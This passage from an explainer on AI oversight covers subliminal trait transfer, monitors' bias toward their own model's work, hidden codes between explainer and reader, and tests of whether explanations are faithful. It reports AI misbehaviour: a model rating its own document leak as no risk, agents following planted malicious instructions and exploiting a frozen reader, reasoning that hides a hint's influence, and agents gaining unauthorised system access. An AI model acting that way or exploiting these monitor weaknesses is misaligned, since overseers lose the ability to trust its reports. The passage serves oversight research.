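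A faithful paraphrase also isn't necessarily neutral. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the model that carried the trait wrote the paraphrases. The result shows that an overseer shouldn't let the explainer, or a copy of it, do the rewording. It doesn't show that a signal would survive rewording by an unrelated model.

It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones. Subliminal learning was strongest at an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

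The effect also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. An overseer could therefore miss the effect by testing a student under the wrong prompt.

Other 2026 results make the effect look less fragile. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight of its new tasks and a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming performance. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrased text passed on a preference for tigers to a version of that model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student can pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes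 more strongly than the original trait. Checking a reader only for the explainer's known faults may therefore miss related traits it has picked up.

Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. In earlier work that did find transfer, traces of the trait remained in the meaning of the text, so inspection might still have caught it.

### Bias towards a model's own work

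Monitors and judges can favour their own model even without a hidden message. Khullar and colleagues review research in which language models systematically preferred their own outputs and those of similar models. One proposed cause is familiarity, since models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and their own text is predictable to them. Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges also favour models that resemble them.

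A model's preference for its own answers isn't always a mistake, because a strong model's answers may be better. Khullar and colleagues removed this ambiguity by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared. In the baseline, the monitor read the action in a new conversation, as material from a user. In the other versions, it rated the action in the same reply that had produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question. The study covered ten models and tasks such as fixing code and handling confidential emails.

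The researchers measured how often a monitor would rate a working code fix above a failing one. The figure was 99% when the monitor gave its ratings in a new conversation, 92% when it gave them in answer to a follow-up question, and 89% when it gave them within the same reply. Ratings rose most for fixes that didn't work. In one experiment, monitors were five times as likely to approve code that an agent had written after following malicious instructions planted in its files.

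Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more time to reason did not consistently help.

Developers could easily miss this bias. When the monitor rated fixes by a different model, it scored 99% even in the formats that suggested the work was its own. A developer who tested the monitor on stored code from other models would have expected it to do far better on its own work than it did.

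The experiments used short, simple tasks, so they don't show how large the bias would be after hours of autonomous work. Starting a new conversation largely avoids the bias but takes more compute, because the monitor has to process the whole record again. Asking the agent a follow-up question can still produce useful evidence, as OpenAI found, if a separate monitor judges the reply.

### What each remedy removes

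Adding a second reader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each reader misses a share m of bad cases, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two readers each miss 10% of bad cases and their mistakes are uncorrelated, both would miss the same case 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 this rises to 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 it rises to 10%, so the second reader would add nothing. An overseer can estimate the correlation by giving both readers the same known bad cases and counting how often they miss the same ones.

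Using a reader from a different model family removes most of the basis for self-recognition and makes it less likely that the explainer and reader already share a convention. The two models can still share mistakes that come from similar training data or ambiguous cases, as even the unrelated models used by Poché and colleagues did. The developer therefore has to measure the models' independence and can't infer it from which company built them.

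Freezing the reader while the explainer trains prevents the two from developing a code together. The explainer can still learn to exploit the frozen reader, as some of Singh and colleagues' coding agents did with GPT-4o. Freezing the reader would also lower an autoencoder's FVE, much of which comes from training both models together.

Separate rewards remove the incentive to cooperate. A company could reward the server monitor for finding faults that the company had planted, rather than for agreeing with the agent's reports. This makes a private code less useful and a shared interest less likely, but it doesn't correct a false belief that both models hold. Khullar and colleagues' monitors also judged themselves leniently without any reward for doing so.

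Having an unrelated model paraphrase an explanation removes information hidden in its wording and order. Paraphrasing doesn't remove a code hidden in the choice of facts, and it can damage exact quotations, figures or program code that the reader legitimately needs. The blog post *note taking without hidden messages* suggests a stronger filter, which is training several explainers on different data from different starting points and keeping only the information they share. Each explainer would probably develop a different code, so this would remove the codes, but it wouldn't remove an error that all the explainers make.

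Human sampling, which OpenAI used to check its neuron labels, adds a reader who doesn't share the models' weights or rewards. A person can notice a strange phrase or a false claim, but not a code that looks like ordinary prose. Samples are also small, and someone who reads 300 explanations at random has only a 3% chance of seeing a problem that affects one in 10,000. The company could use that person's time better by giving them cases where readers from different model families disagree, and having them check the actual backups instead of the report.

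## Testing faithfulness when no person reads the explanation

An explanation can pass tests that reword it or change its reader and still be false. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to decide which car claims to send to an investigator, and the model has learned to send every claim from Northgate Garage, whose repair estimates are usually high. For one of these claims, an explainer writes, "The repair estimate is more than half the value of the car." A machine reader predicts the model's decisions on 100 other claims. It gets 70 right without the explanation and 91 with it, a normalised gain of 70%, although the stated reason is wrong.

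The reader succeeds because high estimates and Northgate usually occur together, and better readers would succeed for the same reason. A test of faithfulness therefore needs evidence about the target model that doesn't depend on the explainer or a reader trained with it.

### Changing the cause that the explanation names

The most direct test is to change the supposed cause, leave everything else alone and run the target model again:

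effect of a cause = rate of the behaviour with the original input − rate with the cause changed

The insurer runs its model 50 times on each version of the claim. The model sends the original to an investigator 46 times. It does so 45 times when the estimate is cut to a tenth of the car's value, and 3 times when only the garage changes. Changing the estimate lowers the referral rate by 2 percentage points and changing the garage lowers it by 86, so the explanation fails the test.

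Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the model's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes its standard from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Although the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, Claude itself produced the answer, so the test would probably have exposed a wrong account of the intermediate step.

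The change in the model's output is what matters, because an edit can make the activations look right without having the right effect on behaviour. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) suggests that edits fitted to the model's outputs reproduce a change in behaviour better than edits fitted to its activations.

Editing the prompt is usually simpler. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE that collects 30 responses to each prompt, picks out an unexpected behaviour, and tries 5 to 15 edits to find its cause. They count a cause as real if changing it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if the rate moves by 15 or less. Each investigation costs $1 to $2.

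One of their cases resembles the insurer's. A user asked Gemma-3-27B what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, and the model looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the model as generating examples of famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. But the name also appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed that default, the model stopped looking up "xqc".

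An intervention can mislead if the edit changes more than one thing. Replacing Northgate with a garage in another town also changes the postcode, which might be the real cause. A true explanation can also fail the test when there is a backup cause. If the model sends any claim that has a high estimate or comes from Northgate, lowering a high estimate on a Northgate claim changes nothing, even though the high estimate would have been enough by itself. Changing the estimate and the garage separately, then together, would reveal the backup cause.

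### Inserting a hint

An overseer often doesn't know which causes to test, so researchers insert one themselves. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C, and keep the cases in which the model switches to C. They then check its chain of thought:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

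In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer could sway a model even when its reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Researchers can measure how often reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the model's answer. If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

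*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Six kinds of hint changed 10,276 answers. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Hints that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate, at 35.5%.

These rates are less precise than they look. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. If the choice of classification method matters this much, such measures of faithfulness seem to need testing themselves, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for doing so.

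The acknowledgement rate also depends on which text the overseer reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calls this thinking-answer divergence. A monitor that receives only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

A model could pass the test by mentioning every hint, whether or not the hint had an effect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes mentioning a hint from being influenced by it by changing the hint either in the prompt or in the written reasoning. If the answer matches the hint in the prompt even when the reasoning contains a different value, the model mentioned the hint but did not use what it wrote.

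The test can also wrongly fail a text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the test treats incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A hint favouring C might lead a model to find a real argument for C, write it down and act on it. The text would then omit the hint but still describe part of how the model reached its answer. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed were faithful by other measures. Giving models more computation also raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

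METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) similarly treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for hard tasks, which can be informative without recording every step. This is a fair reason to read the text, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs to know about the hint, such as one investigating whether users can talk a model into a wrong answer.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, adapted the hint test to descriptions of activations. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a square beside the correct option, then one with a square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read a natural language autoencoder's description of the model's activation at the final square and decided whether the square had caused the error. Rerunning the question without the misleading square showed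 whether the judge was right.

The researchers improved their NLAs in several ways, such as by supplying activations from many layers, but the score on this test did not change. During training, the score stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. But Denamganaï's probe found a hint's influence in another model's activations, so the descriptions may leave out information that the activations contain.

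### Deleting or changing single claims

If a model's answer depends on a sentence in its chain of thought, changing that sentence should change the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models and had the models continue. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks. When the answer stays the same, the model did not need the step as written, although it may have worked the step out again internally.

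The same procedure measures something different when the tester records its effect on a reader. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it makes the reconstruction of an activation clearly worse:

grounding of a claim = reconstruction score with the original claim − score with the claim changed

A claim can be grounded and still be false. In the insurer's case, deleting the sentence about the estimate would return the reader's accuracy to about 70%, so the sentence would pass the test, but this would show only that the reader had relied on that sentence.

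Anthropic's own deletion experiment fits this interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims mattered more than false ones, and that false claims related to the passage mattered more than unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that all false claims would matter equally if the score tracked truth, and that a score tracking closeness to the activation would produce exactly this order.

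Training an explainer to score well on claim tests has had mixed results. When Dingeto rewarded grounding, the explainer raised its score by splitting and merging sentences, but its claims did not improve on a separate check. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a judge could confirm from the passage. Using this reward for only the last 50 training steps made the claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge also couldn't confirm claims about why the target model did something, because the passage doesn't show whether they're true.

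### Randomising the target's weights

An explainer that can see the input may explain a decision without using the target model. To check for this, an overseer can replace the target's weights with random numbers and give the explainer the same inputs and decisions, along with the activations from the randomized model. If the explanations hardly change, they did not depend on anything the target had learned.

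The opposite result, in which the explanations change, is much less informative. The random network's activations will be unlike those the explainer normally receives, so it may produce nonsense. The explanations would then change whether or not the originals were true. Some accurate text may also stay the same, as Heap and colleagues' results for feature labels suggest.

Giving the explainer only the input, without the activations, avoids the problem of unfamiliar activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of a model's activations seemed to provide nothing that the explainer couldn't get from the input. A high score on such a task shows that the explainer reads the input well. Developers can run this control before they choose an evaluation and discard any task on which the activations make no difference.

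### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also train a hidden cause of behaviour into a model, then see whether an explainer finds it. The auditing experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5 worked this way. Unlike the hint in the hint test, this cause can be something in the model's weights, such as a goal, that doesn't appear in the prompt.

An explainer may miss a planted cause because the researchers had it read the wrong layer. In that experiment, an NLA that read activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the hidden motive. An NLA that read a later layer did not, though it frequently mentioned individual biases that followed from the motive.

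Success with planted causes can be just as misleading, because they tend to stand out. In the Taboo models, an auditor can often find the secret word by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why activation tools helped with planted behaviours but not with the natural ones they collected. A natural cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name.

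An auditor should also check whether a model could have guessed the cause without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four of Anthropic's published NLA case studies, including the rhyme and the switch to Russian. Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have saved the researchers time, but these cases are weak evidence that it found something a good guess would have missed.

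Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers know the truth about a model's hidden goals and strategic deception only when they planted them. An overseer has no known answer to check explanations against for a model about to go into public use, and so has to assume that the explainer will do as well on causes nobody planted as it did on planted ones.

### Replacing the reader

A reader that never trained with the explainer can't rely on conventions the explainer developed with its original reader. Dingeto tested this with small models and passages built from templates, so that every fact was known. In all five runs of ordinary training, the explainer and its reader came to rely on some false wording. Changing this wording affected the reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time with the original reader, but only 8% to 23% of the time with a new one.

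True claims kept their effect with the new reader, so that reader wasn't simply worse. A third reader, trained on differently phrased text, gave almost the same results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions from their much larger NLAs, they found little sign of a code, so codes may be more common in small artificial settings.

A false explanation in plain English can still pass the test, because any capable reader will understand the sentence about the repair estimate and make better predictions. A new reader can also learn the code if its developers train it on the explainer's texts.

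Dingeto instead checks claims without a reader of the text. His method, RECAP, trains the target model so that a simple probe can read chosen facts directly from its activations. In a test on Pythia-160M, a small model, an attacker inserted lies into explanations while keeping their reconstruction scores high, avoiding about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have incurred. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% on a model without this training. RECAP covers only facts that the developer chose in advance, and it requires control over the target model's training.

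### One explanation through every test

The insurer can now run all the tests on its explainer, which receives each claim, the decision and the target's activations. For the hint test, the insurer adds a note to some claims saying that a colleague finds them suspicious. For the planted-cause test, it trains a copy of the target to send every claim filed on a Sunday.

| Test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
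| Prediction | The reader gets 91 of 100 decisions right with the explanation and 70 without it | Pass |
| Changing the named cause | Lowering the estimate reduces the rate of investigation from 92% to 90% | Fail |
| Inserted hint | The note changes 60 decisions, and the explainer mentions it in 15 | Fail |
| Deleting the claim | The reader's accuracy falls from 91% to 71% | Pass |
| Random weights | The explainer still blames the estimate in 88 of 100 cases where it did so before | Fail |
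| Planted cause | The explainer names Sunday in 40 of 50 cases | Pass |
| New reader | An unrelated model gets 89 of 100 decisions right with the explanation and 71 without it | Pass |

The explanation passed four of the seven tests, but that count is meaningless because the tests measure different things. The four passes show that the text is useful, that the reader relies on it, that it contains no private code, and that the explainer can find an obvious cause. They don't show whether the estimate caused this decision. The intervention tested that and showed that it did not.

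The explainer also gives the same reason when the target's weights are random, so it is probably inferring a sensible reason from the claim itself. It also leaves out most of the notes that changed a decision. The insurer should therefore distrust the explainer's other accounts until it has tested them.

The insurer could still use the explanation to estimate how many investigators it will need next month. It should not give the explanation to a customer as the reason for an investigation, or use it to fix the model. If Northgate lowered its prices, the reader would predict fewer investigations, but the model would keep ordering them.

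### Models trained to explain their own computations

Interventions can also supply the correct answers for training an explainer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which first appeared in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- **Features:** what kind of input activates this feature?
- **Activation swaps:** how would the answer change if an activation came from a different sentence? For example, replacing an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of" might change "France" to "Italy".
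- **Hints:** how would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint?

For the last two, the researchers made the change, recorded what the target did and used that as the correct answer. An explainer could therefore earn credit only by matching the target's behaviour, however plausible its text was. The feature labels came from an automatic method, so those answers are less certain.

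To test whether a model explains itself better than another model can, the researchers kept the target fixed and trained either a copy of it or a different model as the explainer. The table shows how often each explainer's whole answer was correct when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Activation swaps | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
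| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about half. Training made a far larger difference than the choice of explainer, though the copy of the target did better on both tasks.

For feature descriptions, the target was Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored each explainer out of 100 on how closely its descriptions matched the reference labels. The copy of the target scored 76, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers connected the two models. Reusing the label of the most similar feature in the training data scored 59. With 0.8% of the training data, the copy reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own.

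Li and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to privileged access, a model's ability to use its own internals in a way that another model can't. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, described the features just as well as the copy did, so similar activations may be enough. On the hint task, a copy of the target might also get the right result by working out what it would answer without the hint, with no insight into how the target used the hint.

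Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage on a wider range of behaviours. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each was as accurate about the other model as about itself. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may appear only after more training when the task is this varied.

The training was useful even without privileged access. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing a user's opinion would change its moral judgement. Afterwards, it recognised 82% of the judgements that the opinion had changed and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, recognised 67% and wrongly flagged 12%. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident,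 specific predictions that were often wrong.

A model's behaviour may also change during training, so that it learns to explain an earlier version of itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of only their original behaviour and penalised them for departing from it, but some behaviour changed anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the models described the new behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals.

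The researchers then swapped activations inside a trained model. Swaps that changed its answers also tended to change its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, and that model explained its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. This is some of the best evidence so far that an explanation can depend on the same internal states as the behaviour it describes. But the evidence comes from narrow questions with a few possible answers, and Li and colleagues still recommend checking self-explanations with experiments whenever the stakes are high.

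### Whether people must still be able to read explanations

If models can write, read and test explanations, a developer could let the text drift into whatever form works best for the models. One objection is that people could then no longer hold anyone accountable. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI should not become more capable at the expense of being open to scrutiny. They start from the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of the AI hosting platform Hugging Face and of OpenAI itself. After such an incident, investigators need records they can understand. The insurer's customer, likewise, can't dispute a reason written in a code only models can read.

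People can also spot-check readable explanations. If 2% of explanations contain an error that a person would recognise, someone who reads 150 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. But people can recognise only some errors. An employee might notice that an explanation gives the wrong repair estimate, but would have no reason to doubt that a high estimate caused the investigation.

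Recovery from a failure may be a stronger reason to keep explanations in English. Suppose the insurer discovers that its machine reader has been misinterpreting explanations for six months. If they are in English, employees or another model can reread them. If only the faulty reader could interpret them, the insurer has no usable record of what the target model was doing.

The opposing argument is that making an explanation readable loses information. A language model carries out many computations at once, and Zaman and Srivastava describe a chain of thought as a lossy compression of them into a single sequence of words. The penalty that keeps an NLA's descriptions in English may also lose information. Readability can also reduce accuracy, as with the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments.

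However, information that helps the machine reader doesn't always help the overseer. Reconstruction kept improving as Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs, but after the first 100 steps the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the target had solved a mathematics problem or when someone had written a book. Giving up readability for a better reconstruction score could therefore make an explanation less useful for auditing. A separate translator like Kim and Lee's might also avoid most of the legibility tax, though its explanations might be less faithful.

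The tester also has to understand the claim being tested. To test the claim about the repair estimate, the insurer has to know to change the estimate. If only the trained reader can decode the explanation, the insurer must rely on that reader to interpret it, and the test is no longer independent. Claims about causes therefore need a form that an outside tester can turn into an experiment. A table row that names the input to change and the expected effect would be enough, and a person could read it too. Other material can be unreadable if there is another way to check it, as there was for the 17 million lines of Lean.
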